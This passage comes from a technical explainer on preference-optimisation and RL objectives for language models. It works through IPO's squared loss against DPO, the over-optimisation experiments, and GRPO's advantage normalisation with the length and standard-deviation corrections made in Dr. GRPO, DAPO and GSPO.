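Their experiments with deliberately bad reference policies are more informative. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation, which requires a larger margin, especially on pairs to which the reference policy gives low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for their method. With the ordinary reference policy, the two methods were much closer, at 25.1% and 26.6%, but an older judge model produced those figures, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

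The added margin helps by changing the objective, so the resulting policy is no longer optimal for the classic one. A developer who wants to keep the classic objective and still make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one can start from a better reference policy or lower β. With the reward gap of 0.1 and the reference log-ratio of −2, any β below 0.05 makes the optimal log-ratio positive. The drawback is that lowering β also weakens the pull towards the reference policy on every other answer.

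## IPO: a bounded target for each preference pair

When all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss has no finite minimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the way DPO and the classic pipeline turn preference probabilities into rewards. Their alternative, IPO, uses the preference probability itself as the reward, which leads to a squared loss with a finite target for the log-ratio margin.

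### One objective, two choices of Ψ

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains no scores, only the probability that a person prefers one answer to another:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

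Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset, and $\Psi$ (psi) is any function that never decreases. The paper's symbol for β is τ. The objective compares the policy's answer with an answer from $\mu$, and $\Psi$ converts the probability that the policy's answer is preferred into a reward.

One choice is the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This is the inverse of the logistic function, so under the Bradley–Terry model it turns the preference probability into the score difference $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt and so does not affect the best policy. The result is the classic objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

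IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, instead of the log-odds. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.7%. Under the identity function, the first improvement adds 0.1 and the second only 0.007.

### Why β loses its effect on one-sided labels

If everyone prefers the same answer, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, and so is the reward gap between the two answers. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite, so the losing answer has probability 0 however large β is.

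Small groups of labellers are often unanimous even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single labeller's choice is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the classic pipeline have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but only if the reward loss has a finite minimum. It has no finite minimum when all the labels for a pair favour the same answer.

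A separate reward model has the same infinite optimum on such labels, yet the classic pipeline seems less affected. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because regularisation keeps a reward model's scores finite in practice. Suppose all labels agree on a pair, the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and the reference policy favours neither. The best policy then gives the chosen answer a probability of $\sigma(3/\beta)$, which is 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.57 at β = 10. Because the gap is fixed before policy training starts, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

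In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the reward gap between the two answers is never frozen. A developer can stop DPO early, but then the length of the run controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, which β was meant to control. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which also applies IPO to answers sampled during training, similarly describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation that DPO gives up.

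### Deriving the squared loss

With the identity function, an answer's reward is its average win rate against answers from $\mu$:

$$g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

The first steps of the DPO derivation carry over. Write $m_\pi(x,y,y')$ for the log-ratio margin of $y$ over $y'$. The partition function cancels again, and the optimal policy satisfies

$$m_{\pi^*}(x,y,y')=\frac{g(x,y)-g(x,y')}{\beta}$$

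Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no optimal margin can exceed $1/\beta$.

Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this equation if the win rates were known. The dataset contains only labels, so Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with a label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(m_\pi(x,y,y')-I/\beta)^2\big]$$

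For a single pair, this substitution is wrong. If two answers are equally good, the average label is 0.5 but the difference in win rates is 0. The substitution works across the whole dataset when both answers are independent draws from $\mu$. Because the margin is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$, the labels for each term can be averaged over all opponents drawn from $\mu$, which gives win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the two losses then differ only by a constant. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's doesn't meet this condition.

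Each labelled pair supplies two terms, one with the chosen answer first and a label of 1, the other with the rejected answer first and a label of 0. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the margin, so the average of the two terms is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+m^2\Big]=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(m_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

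Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy and $\mu$ give each a probability of one half, and 80% of people prefer the first. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the answers have average win rates of 0.65 and 0.35. At β = 1, the optimal IPO margin is 0.3, and the first answer gets a probability of $\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.57. The table compares this with DPO.

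| Share preferring the better answer | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.51 |

When preferences are unanimous, β has no effect on the DPO optimum but still controls the IPO optimum. The difference between 0.80 and 0.57 doesn't show that either method is better, since IPO would also reach 0.80 with a β of about 0.22.

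For a single labelled pair at β = 0.1, the IPO target is $1/(2\times0.1)=5$. The next table gives the slope of each loss at different margins. A negative slope means training raises the margin.

| Margin | Slope of DPO loss | Slope of IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 |
| 4 | −0.040 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.031 | +6 |
| 20 | −0.012 | +30 |

At a margin of 8, IPO pushes the margin back towards 5 while DPO still pushes it up. (Only the signs and the trend within each column matter here, because common optimisers rescale gradients.)

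IPO's optimum also depends on where the dataset's answers came from. Suppose answer A beats a weak set of opponents 99% of the time and answer B beats them 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin between A and B is only 0.2. Against stronger opponents, the same two answers might win 60% and 33% of the time, and the margin would be 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model and with full coverage, DPO's optimum would be the same in both cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because IPO's exact solution separates the effect of the sampled answers from that of the reference policy.

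### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems with no prompt and only three or four possible answers. The policy consisted of one adjustable number per answer. They left tests on language models to future work.

In the first experiment, the data contained three answers, with A preferred to B, B to C and A to C. Across ten runs of 18,000 steps, DPO converged to always giving A, regardless of β. IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when β was large. Solving the IPO loss for these three pairs gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

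The second experiment concerned an answer, C, that never wins a comparison. Such answers are common when a dataset is small and the number of possible answers is huge. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove C's probability to 0 for every β, while IPO kept it closer to the reference as β rose. The dataset printed in the paper can't have produced this result, because it contains only A over B and B over A, and neither loss would change C's number with those pairs.

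A third test used four answers with partly circular preferences. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the other two. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the influence of the 99% preference, but that is doubtful. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate, so the exact DPO optimum also puts the fourth answer first. The difference must have come from the sampled data or the optimisation.

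The first experiment is the most convincing of the three because its result follows directly from the shape of the two losses. Whether that result matters for a language model depends on how close training gets to the optimum.

### Over-optimisation in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss becomes flat once the margin reaches a target. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

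As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With weak regularisation, the best results came after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses and ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate under IPO fell little or not at all, whereas at 1 billion parameters it fell almost immediately under every loss.

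Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier measured similar curves for policies trained against a separate reward model. Their formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of true reward, is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular curve.

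Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A developer who wants to stop training when the win rate peaks therefore has to sample answers and judge them.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains models with a variant of IPO, states that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation because its preferences are bounded. The Pythia results support the weaker claim that IPO reduces over-optimisation. They also come from only one model family and one dataset, and a check on Gemma 2 covered only DPO and SLiC.

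IPO can still over-optimise because, like DPO, it controls only the margin and not each answer's probability, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum only if the dataset's source can produce every answer that the reference policy can, and they show in an appendix that otherwise infinitely many policies minimise the loss. No finite dataset comes close to covering everything a language model might write, which helps to explain why Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

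Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference between two paths, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths not in the data.

Reaching the target doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. Chen and colleagues show that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the rejected answer remains more likely, if the reference policy favours that answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability, which is 5 at β = 0.1. If the reference log-ratios are roughly bell-shaped and as widely spread as those Yang and colleagues measured, a margin of 5 would correct the order of only about 4% of all pairs.

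### Comparing the methods at a fair β

IPO's lower divergence at the same β could simply mean that a given β restrains IPO more. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show why. Near a margin of 0, any smooth loss of this kind looks like a squared loss. For DPO the approximation is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\approx\log2-\frac{\beta m}{2}+\frac{\beta^2m^2}{8}$$

which has its minimum at $m=2/\beta$. At β = 0.1 that is a margin of 20, four times the IPO target. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a quarter of the β. (The approximation fails at large margins, where DPO has no minimum.)

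Tang and colleagues then compared six losses on summarisation over a wide range of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences. The squared loss peaked at a β of around 1 and DPO's logistic loss at around 10. In a second test, a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well in this test, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

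These results are compatible with the Pythia curves if IPO helps mainly by limiting the damage from a badly chosen β or an overlong run. They give little reason to expect IPO to peak higher once both methods are well tuned.

Published values of β for IPO are hard to compare. Tang et al. and Rafailov, Chittepu et al. both write the loss as $(\beta m-1)^2$, which makes the target $1/\beta$, twice the original $1/(2\beta)$. *GAW-PO* (2026), whose baselines follow the training recipe of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, uses $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and IPO because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models.

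In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed length normalisation, a β of 0.8 and a learning rate one tenth of DPO's to get good results from IPO. Length normalisation divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so their target margin of 0.625 is an average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, this corresponds to a total margin of 62.5, compared with 5 for a β of 0.1 without normalisation.

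### Clear and marginal preferences

Rho (2025) raises a different objection in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, arguing that IPO's single target for every pair is too high for some pairs and too low for others. A near-tie should produce a small margin and an obvious preference a large one, but at β = 0.1 IPO's target is 5 for both.

This is true of a single label but not of the loss as a whole. If a share $p$ of labels favours one answer and the rest favour the other, the average IPO loss for that pair is

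$$p\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(m+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

and its minimum is at $m=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With β = 0.1, a preference shared by 99% of people leads to a margin of 4.9 and one shared by 55% to a margin of 0.5. Overlapping pairs have a similar effect. In the first bandit experiment the three targets contradict one another, since A's margin over C must equal its margin over B plus B's over C. The best compromise gives A twice as large a margin over C as over B.

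Both effects disappear when a dataset has one label per pair and no shared answers. The policy can then learn how strong a preference is only from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. A mislabelled near-tie also gets the full target of 5 in the wrong direction. The objection therefore applies to IPO as developers usually use it, although the original objective distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones.

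Rho tested IPO, DPO and two adaptive methods by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries. A judge model compared outputs on 1,000 held-out examples, judging each pair once in each order, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Rho's method had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 65 to 68% against IPO and 31 to 35% against DPO, which suggests IPO was the weaker of the two baselines. However, Rho searched only β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for both, and Tang and colleagues had found little difference between the two losses on summarisation after a wider search.

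Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection about prompts in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO and IPO can't improve the policy on the poor prompts without moving it away from the ideal on the good ones. The margin is 0 at the reference policy, and for almost any set of labels, moving the margin away from 0 lowers the loss. The theorem doesn't quantify the damage. They propose a family of losses with separate terms for fitting preferences and for staying close to the reference policy, and it outperformed DPO-style methods in their tests.

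### Adaptive and rating-based variants

A method that adjusts the target to each pair needs an estimate of how strong the preference is. Getting this estimate from the policy itself takes the least extra computation. β-DPO, as Rho describes it, raises β for batches where the policy's average margin is already large, and tends to drop pairs with unusually large or small margins. However, all pairs in a batch share one β, which can become negative when the average margin is very low.

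Rho's method, margin-adaptive DPO, first trains a separate reward model and uses its score gap to weight each pair's DPO loss:

$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\cdot\text{gap})}{\sigma(\text{gap})}$$

The factor $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the weight is 1. If each pair has labels in both orders and in the right proportions, the optimal implicit reward gap is $c$ times the reward model's gap. With a single label per pair, the weight only rescales a loss that still has no finite minimum, so this method doesn't bound the margin as IPO does.

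It nevertheless did well in Rho's tests, with a net win rate of 2 to 11% against β-DPO. Most of the gain came from the treatment of close pairs. Against the original Qwen model, plain DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45%. A version that changed only the weights of clear pairs reached 48 to 52%, and one that changed only the weights of close pairs reached 80 to 83%.

Rho attributes this to learning more aggressively from subtle preferences, but the formula suggests another explanation. With $c=4$, a pair gets a weight of 1.34 if the reward model's scores mildly support its label (a gap of 1), and 0.07 if they mildly contradict it (a gap of −1). The method may therefore work largely by ignoring labels that conflict with the reward model's scores.

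Viano and colleagues instead use datasets that include ratings. The preference pairs in their main experiments come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each answer. Their rating-based version of IPO, called RIPO, has the loss

$$\Big(\beta m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta-\frac12\Big)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the rating of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The target margin becomes $\frac{1}{2\beta}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta_1}$. With β = 0.1 and $\beta_1=0.5$, for example, a rating gap of 1 gives a target of 7 and a gap of 4 gives a target of 13.

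RDPO makes the same adjustment to DPO, but its loss still has no finite minimum on one-sided labels. A third variant, ML-RDPO, keeps the margin finite by adding to the DPO loss a squared penalty on the difference between the rating gap and the implicit reward gap.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two instruction-following benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. RIPO generally did worse than RDPO, so bounding the loss was not in itself an advantage once ratings were available.

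Inaccurate ratings hurt RDPO's performance when the method gave them too much weight. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. As the number of swaps rose, performance fell quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$, which gives the ratings less weight. ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral-7B when only half of the pairs had ratings.

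## GRPO: comparing several sampled answers to one prompt

GRPO trains on answers that the policy has just written, whereas DPO and IPO train on pairs compared before the run began. A scorer grades several answers to the same prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its grade is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for replacing PPO's critic with this average: the critic takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train when only the last token gets a score.

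### One update, step by step

For a prompt $x$, the current policy writes $G$ answers, $y_1,\dots,y_G$. A saved copy of the policy at this moment, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, records how probable each token was. The scorer gives the answers rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's advantage is its standardised reward:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G (r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

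Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If only the last line of a solution is wrong, training lowers the probability of the correct lines just as much. With PPO's critic, the correct lines could in principle get a different advantage from the wrong one.

For each token, GRPO then uses the same probability ratio as PPO:

$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

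Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before it. GRPO maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, ε sets the clipping range and $k_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty. The clipping is also PPO's. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12 in an answer with a positive advantage, or 0.08 in one with a negative advantage. All the ratios equal 1 at the first gradient step, so clipping has an effect only when developers take several steps on the same answers.

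PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it directly in the objective, so that it doesn't affect the advantages. The penalty for one token is

$$k_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

with both probabilities taken at that token. It is never negative, and over tokens drawn from the policy it averages to the KL divergence. Its gradient adds $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to the token's advantage. With β at 0.04, the value in the original experiments, a token that the reference policy finds twice as likely as the policy does gets an extra upward push of 0.04. A token that the policy finds ten times as likely as the reference policy does gets a downward push of 0.036. Advantages are typically around 1, so the penalty is weak unless the policy has almost abandoned a token that the reference policy would use.

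### Three worked groups

The table applies the advantage formula to three groups of scores.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 for each correct answer, −0.58 for each wrong one |
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | 3 | 3.54 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, +1.70 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2 | 0.071 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

In the first group, a verifier marked two of the eight answers correct. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so each answer with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude.

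The second group again shows that advantages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. The answer with a score of 2 ranks second but gets a negative advantage, because the score of 9 raises the mean above 2.

The last group could come from a reward model that scores four answers about equally. Scores of 12, 2, 2 and −8 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the reward model's scores are accurate only to within about 0.1, the order of the answers in the last group is noise, but the update is as large as if one answer were clearly the best and another clearly the worst.

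When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the only gradient comes from the KL penalty and the policy gets no training signal about the task. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Scores are often equal with a verifier, because all the answers to an easy question may be right and all the answers to a hard one wrong. A trained reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so it produces noisy groups like the third one.

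### The DeepSeekMath experiments

The first GRPO experiments started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already had supervised training in mathematics. The researchers used about 144,000 English questions related to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A separate reward model, built from the 7-billion-parameter base model, scored the answers. Its training labels came from a rule that judged whether answers were correct, so it learned to predict correctness rather than human preferences.

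The policy generated 64 answers to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Training used one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect on these results.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The gains on Chinese questions are informative because the reinforcement learning used only English ones. All four rows compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they show that training can work without a critic, but not how well PPO would have done with the same reward model and questions.

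In smaller tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO did better than a method that also samples from the current policy but trains only on the correct answers, weighting them equally. The researchers credit GRPO's graded rewards and its penalties for poor answers, though the tests don't separate their effects.

DeepSeekMath also tests a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the standardised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. A late mistake still lowers the advantage of earlier tokens, but rewards for good earlier steps can offset it. This version worked better than giving each answer one score, but it needs a reward model that can judge partial solutions.

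A third variation dealt with the reward model going out of date as the policy's answers changed. The researchers retrained the reward model on new samples mixed with 10% of older data, made the current policy the new reference policy, and continued training. Accuracy rose again, mostly in the first round.

After GRPO training, the model's majority vote over several answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of them was correct did not rise. In these experiments, GRPO seems to have made correct answers more probable on questions the model could already solve some of the time. It did not noticeably extend the range of questions the model could solve.

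### Dividing by answer length

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective gives each answer the same total weight, so each token of a long answer gets less. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

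Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this length bias may have caused some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. DeepSeek trained that model by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, and many people took its increasingly long answers as a sign of developing reasoning skills. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined had the same problem, because they also divided the loss by answer length, which the standard PPO objective does not call for.

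Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length and removes the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with a verifier. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, while overall accuracy was similar. A test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

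*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides related evidence that learning from wrong answers makes outputs longer. A supervised method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from correct ones.

The effect on accuracy looks small in most tests. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was correct and averaged the results over values of $k$ from 1 to 256. Dr. GRPO scored 89.3 against GRPO's 88.8 in one comparison, 28.5 against 27.7 in another, and 83.4 against 79.2 in a third. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, these figures don't show how much the length correction contributed.

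DAPO, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds up the loss over every token in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. In a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900, each token has a weight of 1/1,000. GRPO's original formula gives the short answer's tokens a weight of 1/200 each and the long answer's 1/1,800. According to *DAPO* (2025), under the original weighting the policy learns too little from good long answers, and training doesn't do enough to discourage gibberish and repetition in bad ones.

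DAPO's formula gives tokens equal weight within a group but not between groups. If one prompt's answers are ten times as long as another's, each of their tokens gets a tenth of the weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, which makes the weight equal between groups as well.

According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), DAPO's token-level loss has become the standard GRPO loss in common packages such as TRL. A recent experiment labelled "GRPO" may therefore include a length correction.

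### Dividing by the standard deviation

When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. It is largest when half the answers are correct. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

How much extra weight is easy to misjudge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, states that such questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the rarer outcome but not of the group as a whole. Writing $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ for the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers, and leaving out clipping, length and the KL penalty, the update from one group is

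$$\frac1G\sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\big)$$

Without the division, the factor in front would be $p(1-p)$. The next table shows both for groups of eight.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division (GRPO) | Factor without (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
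| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 | 0 |

Evenly split groups have the largest factor with or without division by the standard deviation. The division only narrows the gap, so that a group with one correct answer counts 66% as much as an even group instead of 44%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same identity for GRPO and treats the standard deviation as the size of the update. The result applies to right-or-wrong scores. With a reward model's continuous scores, the division can turn a trivial spread into a full-sized update, as in the third worked group.

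The division also changes what training maximises. The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the gradient of $p$, so Dr. GRPO raises the average share of correct answers. For large groups, dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on a hard question counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy has a reason to drop the division, but one who cares more about progress on hard questions may prefer to keep it.

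Dropping the division by the standard deviation also makes every advantage smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with one correct answer, the advantages shrink by a factor of about 3 in a group of eight and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A comparison between the two methods can therefore confuse the effect of the weighting with that of a lower effective learning rate.

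Dr. GRPO's advantage is closely related to that of an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the *other* answers. If two of eight answers are correct, the other seven rewards average 1/7 for each correct answer, so its advantage is 0.86 under RLOO and 0.75 under Dr. GRPO. The RLOO advantage is always $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, and a change in the learning rate can offset this difference.

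### Groups that give no signal

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same verdict is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. When the policy solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight gives no signal 66% of the time and a group of 16 gives none 44% of the time. As training succeeds, more questions give no signal because the policy always gets them right. The batch then contains fewer useful prompts than its size suggests, and its gradient becomes noisier.

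DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with at least one correct and one wrong answer. This requires generating more answers, though the researchers report that the model reached the same accuracy sooner. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 answers per prompt and added their changes one at a time. The table gives the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

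| Training setup (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | 42% |
| Replace groups with equal scores | 50% |

Replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward brought the largest gain, 8 points. The token-level loss, which corrects for answer length, added only 1 point, and the researchers kept it mainly because it made training more stable. The order in which the changes were added may have affected the size of each gain. The final score of 50% beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, with half as many training steps.

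DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20% to counter a loss of variety in the answers. With an upper limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch of answers, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, so common tokens can become dominant more easily than rare ones can gain probability. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It still divides by the standard deviation.

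### One probability ratio per answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, address instability in large training runs. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's standardised advantages but replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

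GSPO takes the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios and clips it the way GRPO clips each token's ratio. As a result, each answer either contributes to the update in full or drops out.

They argue that the token ratios are noisy because each depends on a single sampled token, and that the noise builds up over long answers. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, one gradient step changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, which made individual token ratios swing widely. To make GRPO converge, the team had to record which experts each answer had used and force the model to reuse them.

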